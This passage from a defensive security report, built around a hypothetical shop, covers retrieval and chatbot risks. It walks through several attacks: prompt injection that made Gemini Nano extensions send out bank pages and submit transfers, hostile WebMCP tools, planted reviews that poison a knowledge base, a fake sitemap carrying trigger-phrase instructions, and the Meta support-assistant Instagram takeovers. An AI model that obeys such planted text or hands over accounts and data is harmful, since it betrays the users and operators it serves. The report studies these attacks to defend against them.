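| 480,000 Wikipedia passages (7.5 GB) | no result | 23–72 ms |

WebANNS does its arithmetic in WebAssembly, a compiled format that runs faster than JavaScript. It also records which vectors are missing from memory and fetches them from IndexedDB in batches, whereas MeMemo prefetches the ones it predicts it will need. When 98 percent of a 50,000-passage collection fitted in memory, MeMemo took between 5 and 23 seconds and WebANNS took at most 142 milliseconds.

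The largest improvement Liu and colleagues report is 744-fold, on the 60,000-passage collection, which is just below the size at which MeMemo's page crashed. On the smallest collection the gain is a few milliseconds. The times also leave out turning the question into a vector, which the browser has to do before it can search. Still, search speed is no longer a reason to keep a shop's index on a server. Building the index is slower. MeMemo took 94 minutes for a million vectors on a laptop with 64 GB of memory, so an operator with a large collection should build the index in advance.

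### What stays on the device

Wang and Chau recommend browser-side search for finance, education and medicine, where people may not want to upload their documents. How much it protects them depends on where the model runs.

If a remote model writes the answer, the browser has to send it the question and the retrieved passages. Only the vectors and the rest of the collection stay in the browser. The retrieved passages are the ones closest to the visitor's question, so they can reveal private information even when a system is, as Liu and colleagues put it, "only sending essential data to cloud-based web services". For example, someone who asks a tax site about a redundancy payment sends the letter about the redundancy.

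Wang and Chau's demonstration retrieves ten passages per question and can pass them to either a local model or GPT-4 on OpenAI's servers. With GPT-4, twenty questions could upload 200 passages, which may be most of a personal collection.

Larkfield has little privacy to gain from running retrieval in the browser. Its product pages are public, and the only private item, Ana's question, leaves the browser anyway.

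*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) lists two ways to avoid sending passages to a remote model. A small model on the device can write the answer, or the software can fill in a template. A site could also show the visitor the best passage itself. This reply is less fluent but needs no language model and can't misstate the source.

### Access rights and what vectors reveal

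Visitors can read everything in an index that their browser downloads. If Larkfield labelled some passages "staff only" and had the search script skip them for customers, a customer could still read them with the browser's developer tools. Larkfield could prevent this by keeping separate indexes for staff and customers and having the server check who is asking before it sends one. An employee who leaves the company may still have a copy of the staff index.

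Vectors carry much of the meaning of the text, so an operator who sends only the vectors and keeps the text on the server can still leak information. WebANNS already stores the two separately, linked by an identifier, to save memory, but this separation doesn't stop anyone with the same embedding model from testing a guess about the text. For example, a competitor could embed the sentence "Larkfield will stop selling the Tern in March" and compare it with every stored vector. A score close to 1 would suggest that a similar passage exists.

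In embedding inversion, an attacker recovers text without guessing it, by training a model on many pairs of texts and vectors to produce the text from its vector. Such models can recover short passages, sometimes nearly word for word, but usually do worse on long ones. Palanisamy and colleagues therefore count embeddings and search indexes among the ways private information leaks. Larkfield should give a vector the same access rules as the passage it came from.

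### What a hostile script can change

Browsers separate IndexedDB by origin, so a malicious site in another tab can't open Larkfield's index. But a plugin script included directly in Larkfield's pages can, and so can a script injected through an XSS flaw. Either script can read the passages and vectors, record Ana's questions, or replace the search function with one that always returns a passage the attacker chose. If the index contains Ana's own documents, the script can copy those too.

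Encrypting the database wouldn't help much, because the page's own scripts must be able to decrypt it. IndexedDB also keeps its contents after the tab closes, so a changed index can continue to produce false answers after Larkfield removes the script, until the site replaces the index.

Palanisamy and colleagues list tampering with a local index among the threats to on-device retrieval and mention that such systems have limited capacity for monitoring. Larkfield's server logs wouldn't record a change made inside Ana's browser.

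### Passages from a browser are visitor input

The server can't verify whether the passages in a request came from the index it sent out or were written by the visitor. It should treat them as visitor input, with no more authority than the visitor's question. If it puts them in the system prompt, a visitor can write instructions that carry the operator's authority, much as with a forged conversation history.

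Often the tampering hurts only the person who does it. If Ana rewrites the Tern passage in her own browser, she gets a false answer that nobody else sees. Other people can suffer in these cases:

- The server saves answers and reuses them, so the next customer with the same question gets the answer to Ana's altered passage.
- The chatbot has tools. A visitor supplies a passage stating that Larkfield refunds stoves without a return, and the model issues the refund.
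- Visitors share indexes. MeMemo can export one as a file for colleagues to load, and an altered file gives all of them the same false passages.
- A compromised supplier's script changes the index in every customer's browser.

Larkfield could address some of this by signing each passage's identifier, version, text and vector together. Leaving out the vector would still allow the Heron attack, and leaving out the version would let someone replace the current refund policy with last year's.

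A check in the browser catches a file that someone altered in transit, but a hostile script on the page can skip the check. Checking on the server catches invented text, though a visitor can still submit a genuine passage that doesn't answer the question, such as one about the wrong stove.

It is usually simpler for the browser to send only the identifiers of the passages it found. The server looks up its own copy of the text, checks whether this visitor may read each passage, and then calls the model. The visitor therefore can't change the wording of the passages. The server has to store them, but it still doesn't have to search them. Ana's own documents have to remain visitor input because the server has no copy of them.

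### Widgets that read the page

A page-reading widget doesn't need an index. When a visitor asks a question, the widget sends it along with the text of the open page. On a product page, this text includes the reviews. On an account page, it could include the visitor's address and past orders, which would then go to the plugin company and the model provider. An operator can limit this with an allowlist of the parts of each page that the widget may read.

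The copied text is visitor input as well, because Ana can edit the page in her browser before the widget reads it. For public pages, the server can fetch the text itself from the page's address. This keeps Ana's edits out of the text, but a stranger's review on the page will still be included.

Browser makers face the same problem with their own assistants. Google describes the model that plans actions for Gemini in Chrome as "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection" because it reads untrusted pages. Google trains the model on known attacks and has added a second model to check proposed actions.

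### A model supplied by the browser

Chrome's Prompt API lets a page's script send text to Gemini Nano, a small language model that Chrome downloads and runs on the visitor's computer. The API became available to ordinary websites in Chrome 148, which Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* dates to 5 May 2026. Browser extensions had been able to use it since June 2025. The API doesn't search a collection, but a site can combine it with an index like MeMemo's so that the question, passages and answer all stay on the device.

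Many customers can't use Chrome's built-in model. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025, updated May 2026), it requires a desktop computer or a Chromebook Plus, 22 GB of free disk space, and either a graphics card with more than 4 GB of memory or a processor with at least four cores and 16 GB of memory. It accepts English, Japanese and Spanish. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* that the model itself takes up only about 4 GB, and users can turn it off in Chrome's settings.

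Larkfield would therefore need another option for customers on phones. MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, suggests falling back to a cloud service, and Google's Firebase guide, *Build hybrid experiences in Web apps with on-device and cloud-hosted models*, explains how. The Chrome team's launch notice, *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), invites developers to write polyfills (scripts that imitate a missing browser feature) and mentions cloud services as one way to power them. With a cloud-powered polyfill, the same line of code could keep Ana's question on her laptop but upload it from her phone, so a site that promises on-device answers has to check which model it is using each time.

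The page's script writes every message in the session, including the system prompt, so a visitor can change any of them. That affects only the visitor unless the site uses the model's output elsewhere, in which case it is accepting visitor input. Google's documentation has an example that turns written feedback into a rating from 0 to 5. If Larkfield scored its reviews this way and its server accepted the result, anyone could submit a 5.

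*The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security vendor TrendAI, warns that any HTTPS site can run the model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. According to MDN, though, the visitor must have interacted with the page recently before a session can start. A plugin script included directly in the page can use the model, but a frame from another origin can use it only if the surrounding page allows it.

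### Chrome's security guidelines and a worked attack

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* require the browser's developers to assume that an attacker who can control any part of a model's input can control all of its output. Developers therefore can't use a model to clean untrusted data. The guidelines also warn that a model shared between several purposes may leak traces of earlier inputs, so developers need to keep sessions apart. Users should be able to see when a feature uses a model and where its input came from, and they should review generated text before it goes to anyone else.

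The API's designer, Domenic Denicola, took a narrower view in August 2025. A group that reviews new browser features for the web standards body W3C had complained that the proposal didn't clearly address prompt injection. He replied that injection "is not a concern here", because the developer supplies the prompts and the API gives nobody else a way to add any (W3C TAG, *Prompt API*, 2025). He also showed that the review contained several errors, including quotations that didn't exist, and the group apologised.

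Denicola is right about the API itself, but developers can put other people's text into their prompts. Google's documentation suggests doing this in its first proposed use, which is answering questions about the content of a page. Chromium's rule applies once the prompt contains text from a stranger, such as a review.

Mint Security, a security consultancy, built two small Chrome extensions to test attacks through the text of web pages. In both, Gemini Nano read each page the user opened and chose among general tools for filling in forms, clicking and sending web requests. One extension planned all its actions at once, and the other took one step at a time and checked the result. In the first test, the user had a bank's page open in one tab and a news article in another. A comment under the article posed as a security notice and listed the actions to take. The extension that planned all its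 actions at once copied the bank page to an outside server, then filled in and submitted the transfer form, while the user was still looking at the article. In the second test, a comment got an extension to send out the contents of every other open tab.

This extension required the model to answer in a fixed JSON format, but the attack still worked because the harmful actions were valid JSON. One wording of the attack failed in all five attempts, while others succeeded in all five.

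Mint Security wrote the extensions itself and gave them permission to act in every tab. The same-origin policy keeps an ordinary web page out of the bank's tab, so an assistant on Larkfield's page could do only what Larkfield's own scripts can do. The test shows that running a model locally doesn't protect the user from injection. The model sent nothing to Google, but the extension's tools sent the data to the attacker, so the consultancy calls local processing a privacy guarantee rather than a security one.

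Limiting a model to a short list of answers reduces the damage an injected instruction can do. Dobler (2026), in *Chrome testet die Decisions API für lokale Entscheidungsmodelle*, reports that Chrome is testing an interface in which a local model picks from options the developer provides. An injected instruction could still make the model pick the wrong option, but it couldn't add a new one, such as a bank transfer.

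### The dispute over the Prompt API

Google's case for the API is mainly practical. Bogadi argues that a shared model means visitors don't have to download a separate one for each site, and that it lets developers do things that Chrome's narrower interfaces, such as the one for summaries, don't cover. Chrome's team does not promise that different browsers will give the same answers. In the discussion under the notice, Reilly Grant of Chrome defends letting the browser choose the model.

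Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposes the API because of its effect on interoperability, the principle that a page should work in any browser. CyberInsider reports that Mozilla's Jake Archibald expects "severe negative consequences" for interoperability. According to a summary by daily.dev, Mozilla fears that developers will tune their prompts to the quirks of one model, as they once wrote pages for one browser. It also objects that Chrome's users must accept Google's policy on prohibited uses, and that Google overstated developers' support. It wants more trials through browser extensions before the API becomes a standard. Mozilla's objections are about who controls the web and do not depend on the model being attacked.

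Microsoft had worked with Google on the design, but its engineer Alex Russell wrote on 4 May that Edge would turn the Prompt API off for now. He doubted that sites would keep working across different models and versions. Ten days later, Google's *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* (2026) still listed Edge as supporting it. MDN lists Mozilla and Apple's WebKit team as opposed to the API. On 22 May, the group that approves new features for Chrome's engine asked the API's team to consider a public test suite and an open-source version, and to accept changes that might break existing sites if they improved interoperability.

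A rival proposal, Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser*, would have each page name the exact model it needs and let users grant or withdraw permission for each site. That would address part of Mozilla's complaint and the lack of a consent prompt.

A developer may test a prompt against injection on Gemini Nano, but the browser can later replace the model without notifying the page. Chrome moved from the second to the third version of Nano during the API's trial, and Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* has been testing Gemma 4 in its place. Test results could change in either direction with the next model, so Mint Security's zero out of five could become five out of five.

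### Scripts that change the tools a page offers

A newer interface, WebMCP, lets a page offer tools such as "apply coupon" or "check out" to a visitor's AI agent, so the agent does not have to find the right buttons. The page's scripts register these tools while the page is open. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if one of those scripts is hostile, for example because someone has compromised an advertising supplier.

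In the tests, agents based on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, buying goods and updating a driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and data from the task reached the attacker. The table shows averages for four of the attacks.

| What the hostile script does | Attack succeeds | Agent finishes the task |
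|---|---|---|
| Removes a genuine tool and registers its own under the same name | 94% | 18% |
| Registers its own tool under that name before the site does | 100% | 17% |
| Adds a tool whose description presents it as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Buries that instruction in a description of 1,203 words | 36% | 85% |

The added tools succeed less often but are harder to notice, because the user usually gets what they asked for. The low completion rates for replaced tools are partly due to how the experiment was set up. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a more convincing fake tool could return a normal-looking result and let the agent continue.

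Newer models resisted misleading tool descriptions somewhat better, but they were no better at resisting tool replacement, which had worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is expected because the agent has only one tool with the right name and nothing to compare it with.

The results for individual parts of a tool's description are less reliable. With a label marking the tool as read-only, the success rate was 87 percent in one experiment and 6 percent in another. In the experiment with the higher rate, the comparison tool also had a different name, so the label may not have caused the result.

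A hostile script on Larkfield's page can already read the page and whatever Ana types there. It may also use the agent to get information that was never on the page, such as details the agent collected earlier in the task.

Lee and colleagues tried two defences. One stopped scripts from other origins from registering a tool under a name already in use, and the other restricted the data that tools from other origins could receive. With both in place, no attack in the table succeeded. In most attempts the agent still called the hostile tool, but no data reached the attacker because the restriction, like the limit on the refund tool, was enforced outside the model.

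However, the experiment used a polyfill rather than Chrome's own version of WebMCP, and simulated the origin checks in software between the page and the agent. In a real browser, a supplier's script included directly in Larkfield's page runs with Larkfield's origin, so a check on origin alone would let it through. The browser would have to record which script registered each tool, as Lee and colleagues also recommend. Until browsers do that, Larkfield's best protection is to keep suppliers' scripts off pages that offer tools, or to confine them to frames with a separate origin.

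## User-supplied content in a chatbot's knowledge base

A stranger can change what Larkfield's chatbot reads by posting a review, without a hostile script or a forged request. Researchers call it knowledge-base poisoning when someone plants text in the collection a chatbot searches and that text changes the answers other people get.

### How a review loses its author

In a browser, the reviews of the Tern stove appear in their own box, each with a name, a date and a star rating. The box disappears when the crawler reduces the page to plain text. Chunking software then splits the text by token count, regardless of who wrote each part, so one chunk can start with Larkfield's description of the stove and end with a customer's advice about refunds. The chunk's label, if it has one, is often just the address of the page, which is on Larkfield's own site.

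Kaya and colleagues ran the crawlers of 17 plugins on test pages and found that 15 took in text written by third parties. Seven of those 15 put retrieved text in the system role, where a review has the same rank as Larkfield's instructions. Four used the assistant role, three the user role and one the tool role. The seven that used the system role were on about 12,900 of the 17,474 sites in April 2025, based on the researchers' counts for individual plugins. The researchers inferred some of these roles from the chatbots' answers, so a few may be wrong.

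Many plugins recrawl the site on a schedule, so a new review can enter the knowledge base without anyone at Larkfield adding it. When a plugin copies the open page into the model's input, a review takes effect as soon as the page displays it.

### How many shops are exposed

To find out how often this happens, Kaya and colleagues randomly selected 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. Without planting any content, the researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about existing reviews, such as why a named customer had complained about a product. Thirteen replied with details that were only in the reviews.

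With a sample of 100, the true share for this plugin could be from about 8 to 21 percent. The researchers probably undercounted, since they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. They also checked only for reviews and comments. Guest posts, social media feeds and support threads can get into a knowledge base the same way, and a planted form entry can make a model leak customer records. But a chatbot that repeats a review won't necessarily follow an instruction in one; the researchers tested that separately.

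### The two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave the first formal account of the problem. An attacker chooses *M* target questions *Q_i* and a false answer *R_i* for each. The attacker then adds a set of planted passages Γ to the knowledge base *D*, chosen to maximise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\ D\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\big]$$

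Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of passages that the search returns for the question, and the bracket equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the share of target questions on which the attack succeeds.

A planted passage therefore works only if the search returns it for the target question (the retrieval condition) and the model gives the false answer after reading it (the generation condition).

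Suppose a fraudster wants customers who ask "How do I return a Tern?" to call a certain number. A review that praises the stove's flame and mentions the number might change the answer, but the search will probably rank Larkfield's returns page above it. To match the question, the review also needs to describe wanting to return a Tern. Zou and colleagues built their passages this way, with one part that resembles the question and another that states the false answer.

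They also tested each part alone. The table gives results for a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, with five planted texts per question.

| What the planted texts contain | Planted texts the search returned | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the false answer | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

These figures overstate the danger to a shop. The search returned five passages, so the attacker usually supplied everything the model read about the question. The tests mainly used PaLM 2, a model from 2023. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, which is closer to a single review.

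### One planted passage among ten

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, repeated the single-passage attack on GPT-5-mini with 921 factual questions. The search returned ten passages, at most one of them planted. The success rate is roughly the product of the two conditions:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{returned})$$

A plainly written false passage reached the model for 61.5 percent of questions and changed the answer in 52.1 percent of those cases, or about 32 percent of all questions. A second kind of passage repeated the question and described the sources that disagreed with it as outdated. It reached the model almost every time and changed the answer for 83 percent of questions. Korn attributes 32 points of the 50-point difference to more persuasive wording and 18 to better retrieval.

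Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found retrieval much harder than Korn did. Across 11 test collections, the search never returned their planted instructions for ordinary questions until they added a short prefix tuned to the question. With the prefix, retrieval was almost certain. The results probably differ because Korn's plain passages were about the subject of the question, while an instruction to run a program or visit a link usually isn't.

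A review has an advantage in search because it sits on the product's own page, often in the same chunk as the product's name. A shop's knowledge base is also small, so fewer genuine passages compete with the review. Larkfield shouldn't rely on its search to exclude a planted review.

How a system reads the passages also affects the result. For each system, the next table covers only the questions it answered correctly without an attack and for which the planted passage reached the model.

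| How the system works | Plain false passage succeeds | Persuasive passage succeeds | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches once and answers | 49% | 82% | 6.4 s |
| Lets the model search again | 15% | 44% | 11.0 s |
| Lets the model write code to compare about 2,600 passages | 16% | 24% | 79.5 s |

The third system also reads far more genuine text, and Korn can't separate that effect from the effect of the method. A shop would probably gain less from either of the slower systems. Wikipedia may state a fact in several places, but Larkfield may have only one passage about returns, in which case a second search would find nothing new. Few customers would wait 80 seconds for a reply.

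### A comment that promotes a competitor

Korn's planted passages state false facts, whereas Kaya and colleagues planted an instruction in their replica of the water-bottle shop. Their comment on a product page named and praised the bottle, and included an instruction for the chatbot to search the web for Hydro Flask, a competing brand, and summarise the results with links. An honest customer then asked about the bottle. The attack succeeded if the chatbot ran the search and gave the customer links from the results.

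The researchers varied where the retrieved text went in the model's input and whether tags marked its beginning and end. They used the same 11 models and three system prompts as in their tests of forged messages, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows the average success rate for two of the prompts.

| Where the retrieved text went | Basic prompt, no tags | Basic prompt, tags | Strict prompt, no tags | Strict prompt, tags |
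|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41% | 39% | 35% | 30% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI only) | 38% | 8% | 24% | 2% |
| User message | 31% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 18% | 10% | 21% |
| Tool message | 13% | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The tool role did best because the instruction hierarchy ranks it lowest, so models learn to give instructions there the least weight. The row for a separate system message with tags leaves out the Gemini models, which were the easiest to fool, so it appears to do better than the tool role. Counting only OpenAI's models, the tool role with tags scored 4 and 0 percent. Under the strict prompt with tags, no OpenAI or Anthropic model followed a comment in the tool role in 80 runs, and all the successful attacks were on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

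Tags helped OpenAI's models most, possibly because OpenAI trains them to ignore commands inside such markers. But tags could also make a model more likely to follow the comment. When the text arrived as an assistant message under the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the comment in nine of ten runs with tags and never without them.

When the plugin appended the text to the system prompt, some of the stronger models did worst. Under the basic prompt without tags, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini 2.5 models followed the comment in 50 to 100 percent of runs, while the other six models never did. Kaya and colleagues think this is because more capable models are better at following extra instructions in a system prompt, including, in this case, one written by a stranger. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the comment nine times out of ten in the system prompt but only once in the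 tool role. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1-mini ignored the comment at the end of the system prompt but obeyed it nine times out of ten in a separate system message.

In a smaller follow-up, blunter instructions were sometimes about four times as effective, so these rates are not an upper limit for models of that generation. The researchers reported the problem to the makers of the two most popular plugins, and neither had done anything about it when the paper appeared in November 2025.

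### Comments and profiles indexed as company pages

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes two ways to get text into a support chatbot's knowledge base. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write for Intigriti, which runs programmes through which businesses pay for reports of security flaws.

In the first case, a comment planted on a company's forum mentioned a promotional code that didn't exist. The chatbot's crawler indexed the forum along with the company's help pages. When a customer asked about discounts, the chatbot found the comment and cited it as a source. In the employees' console, the citation looked the same as one to an internal document, so employees who checked the answer could easily have missed the problem.

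In the second case, the attacker passed off a user profile as the site's sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages. Crawlers look for this file at a few standard addresses. Some sites put each user's username directly after the domain name in the profile's address and don't reserve the sitemap addresses. The attacker registered "sitemap" as a username on such a site, and the crawler then read the profile as one of the company's own files on every visit. The profile contained instructions that took effect only when a customer typed a particular phrase, so an operator who tested the chatbot with ordinary questions would have noticed nothing.

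Larkfield can prevent the second attack by reserving such names and putting all profiles under a separate path. A crawler with an allowlist of staff-written pages would skip both the profile and the forum. It would still collect the reviews on product pages, because they share an address with Larkfield's own text.

### Leaving customers' text out

The most reliable way to keep reviews out is not to crawl product pages at all. Larkfield's shop software presumably stores descriptions and reviews separately, so staff could export only the descriptions and upload them, which many plugins allow. Someone would then have to keep the export up to date, and many small shops use a crawler to avoid that work.

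For shops that keep the crawler, Kaya and colleagues built a tool called UGCBuster. It groups the text on a page by its position in the HTML and asks a language model to look for signs of user-supplied content, such as usernames, timestamps and question-and-answer threads. It then finds the smallest container that holds all the flagged text, which the operator can tell the crawler to skip.

The researchers checked UGCBuster by hand on three pages from each of ten shops. It found every container of user-supplied content and wrongly flagged one other container, at a cost of about $0.05 per page. A shop with 1,000 pages would pay $50 to check them all, or much less if its product pages share a template and it checks only a few. But finding no misses at ten shops is still consistent with misses at up to one shop in four. UGCBuster's model also reads the reviews, so an attacker could write a review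 meant to pass as company text, and the researchers report no test of this.

### Roles and labels

If Larkfield indexes reviews, the easiest improvement is to put retrieved text in the tool role, which takes a small change to the plugin's code. The plugin's maker has to make that change unless the shop runs its own software. The tool role also does little against false information, because a model that correctly treats a review as information rather than instructions may still pass on a fraudulent refund number.

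A provenance label, which records who wrote a passage, could help with this. Larkfield would split the page at the edge of the review box so that no chunk mixes authors, then store "staff" or "customer" with each chunk. The label has to come from the shop's records, because attackers can imitate signs of authority in the text. *ToxicRAG* (2026), for example, describes a single-passage attack in which the attacker explains why the old answer supposedly changed and cites several invented authorities.

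If the label is only added to the model's input, it works only if the model takes it into account. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) makes the same objection to prompts that tell a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. Such prompts reduce the risk, but they still rely on the model to separate data from instructions.

The shop's software can enforce the label more reliably. For questions about refunds, prices or contact details, it could search only the chunks written by staff. It would have to recognise those questions, which is harder when a customer asks about a stove's performance and a refund in the same sentence. If the type of question is unclear, the software should leave the reviews out. This needs more engineering than the other measures, and none of the experiments described here tested how well it works in a shop.

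### Checking text before it enters the index

Larkfield could also hold back new text until someone approves it. This takes staff time and delays updates, and it doesn't work with plugins that copy the open page, because they have no index to protect.

A reviewer can also miss text that only the model sees. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) warns that a product review or support ticket can contain instructions that are invisible to people. Software can remove much of this. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions in places such as hidden text, image descriptions and invisible characters. They combined three measures:

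- removing hidden HTML elements and risky attributes;
- converting unusual characters to standard ones and deleting invisible ones;
- requiring the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence.

Together these measures reduced the attacks' success rate from 24.9 to 4.7 percent. An operator needs both to remove hidden elements and to normalise invisible characters, because each step did almost nothing against the other kind of attack. Removing hidden elements added 31 milliseconds to a typical response of about one second. The two steps lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. About half of the attacks that still worked used instructions in plain sight, which cleaning can't remove. The models tested were older open ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

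Filters that look for suspicious wording do worse. A common kind measures perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a language model, and rejects high-scoring texts. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, compared 300 genuine snippets from sites such as Reddit with 300 that had planted text added. The snippets with planted text scored lower on average because a language model had written the additions, so the filter would tend to reject real comments and keep the planted ones. According to *Cordon-MAS* (2026), newer attacks also train a model to write passages that survive filtering and paraphrasing.

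Several filters together do better than one, but some risk remains, according to a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences cited in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026). Defences can also cause errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without each defence and found that some defences produced the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not. Counting only the attacks a filter stops misses these errors, so tests should include questions that the chatbot already answers correctly.

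For most small shops, leaving reviews out of the chatbot's knowledge base is the better choice. It takes less work than checking each review and protects against false claims as well as instructions written to manipulate the chatbot.

### What a shop loses without reviews

Reviews contain information that a shop doesn't have or doesn't publish, such as whether the Tern stays lit in strong wind or which part breaks first. A chatbot that can't read them has to rely on Larkfield's own description, so it may give Ana an answer that is faithful to its sources but too favourable to the stove.

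No study here measured this loss in a shop. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who blocked eight sites with user-supplied content from an AI research assistant and reran 176 questions. Its reports' average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although each report cited about two fewer sources. The researchers caution that these scores mainly reflect how well the model writes and may not capture the value of first-hand experience. A shop's customers may well miss the reviews more, since many of their questions are about how a product holds up in use.

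Some features can't work without customer reviews. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a product recommender that summarises the good and bad points customers mention. An attacker could plant a review to promote one product or discredit another, even though the recommender has no tools for the attacker to misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that moderators of online forums about dietary supplements have already seen attempts to manipulate AI answers with planted posts.

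Larkfield can keep some of the benefit by separating reviews from the support chatbot. The simplest way is to show matching reviews beside the answer, unedited and under the customers' names, without passing them through the model. If Larkfield wants a summary, a model without tools or access to customer data can read each review separately and return only a score from 1 to 5 for a few fixed topics, such as performance in wind. Ordinary code then checks the scores and averages them. If 200 reviews already have a score for wind, one planted review can shift the average by at most 4/201, or about 0.02 points, whatever instructions it contains. An attacker would need many fake reviews to make a visible difference, and the shop can look for those with the checks it already uses for star ratings.

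## Chatbots that can act on customer accounts

A support chatbot is more useful to Ana if it can act on her account. When her stove arrives dented, she wants the chatbot to issue a refund rather than link to the returns page. Some operators have therefore moved from chatbots that only answer questions to ones that look up orders, change addresses, send email and reset passwords. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes fetching account details and issuing refunds among its examples of tools.

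Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish". It could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the US and Canada. These people are harder to serve safely than logged-in customers because they haven't yet proved who they are. By the end of May, attackers had used Meta's AI support to get into other people's Instagram accounts.

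### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about a fault at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, recorded usage statistics in a protected folder, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system would not have let the customer do this directly.

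Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to indicate which it was using. His remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. Customers have no capability for the billing file, so they could not direct the compiler to it.

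Larkfield's server is in a similar position, because it runs the model's tool calls with its own permissions on behalf of whoever is typing. In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, reporting on that advice, adds that the traditional fixes don't apply to language models. An operator can still apply them to the ordinary software that runs the tools.

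### How the Instagram takeovers worked

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* was the first report of the attack. The attackers had shared videos of it on Telegram, a messaging service. Krebs on Security (2026) describes most of the steps, and Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, quotes an account of the last two:

1. The attacker connects through a VPN, which makes the traffic appear to come from near the account owner's home, so Instagram's location checks raise no alarm.
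2. The attacker starts a password reset and opens a chat with the support assistant.
3. The attacker gives the owner's username and asks the assistant to link a new email address.
4. The assistant sends a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker types the code into the chat.
5. The assistant displays a button for resetting the password, and the attacker chooses a new one.

The code proves only that the attacker can read their own inbox, although it looks like an identity check. It would have proved ownership of the account only if it had been sent to an address the owner had registered earlier.

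In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says the recovery system should have compared the requester's address with the one on the account and refused if they differed. It says a bug caused the system to send a password-reset link to the requester's address instead. The videos show a code and a button rather than a link, so Meta may have simplified the sequence or the attackers may have had two methods. In either case, the system did not check the requester's address against the account.

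The victims reportedly included the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force. Attackers also advertised stolen short usernames, which collectors buy. Many reports also list the Obama White House account, but according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta disputes that attackers used the same method to take over this account.

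### How many accounts, and for how long

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected in total. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes "at least 20,225", but the figure is more likely a maximum. In its letter, Meta describes its count of 37 for Nebraska as an upper bound, because some owners may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts. The Nebraska count also covers only accounts without two-factor authentication. If Meta counted the national total the same way, the total excludes owners whose password was reset by an attacker who was then blocked by two-factor authentication.

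Reports disagree about whether two-factor authentication kept the attackers out. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* and Quartz (2026) both state that the attack bypassed it, and CPO Magazine mentions victims who believed the same. Meta's letter states that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers said the same on Telegram. Their agreement is good evidence that the protection worked, because Meta had a reason to play the attack down and the attackers had a reason to boast.

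Some of the confusion probably comes from the one-time code. For example, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the attackers as changing the email address and then completing two-factor authentication. The victims who reported a bypass may also have faced a different attack. *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (Malwarebytes, 2026) mentions a report of a second attack that used a modified Instagram app and hidden characters.

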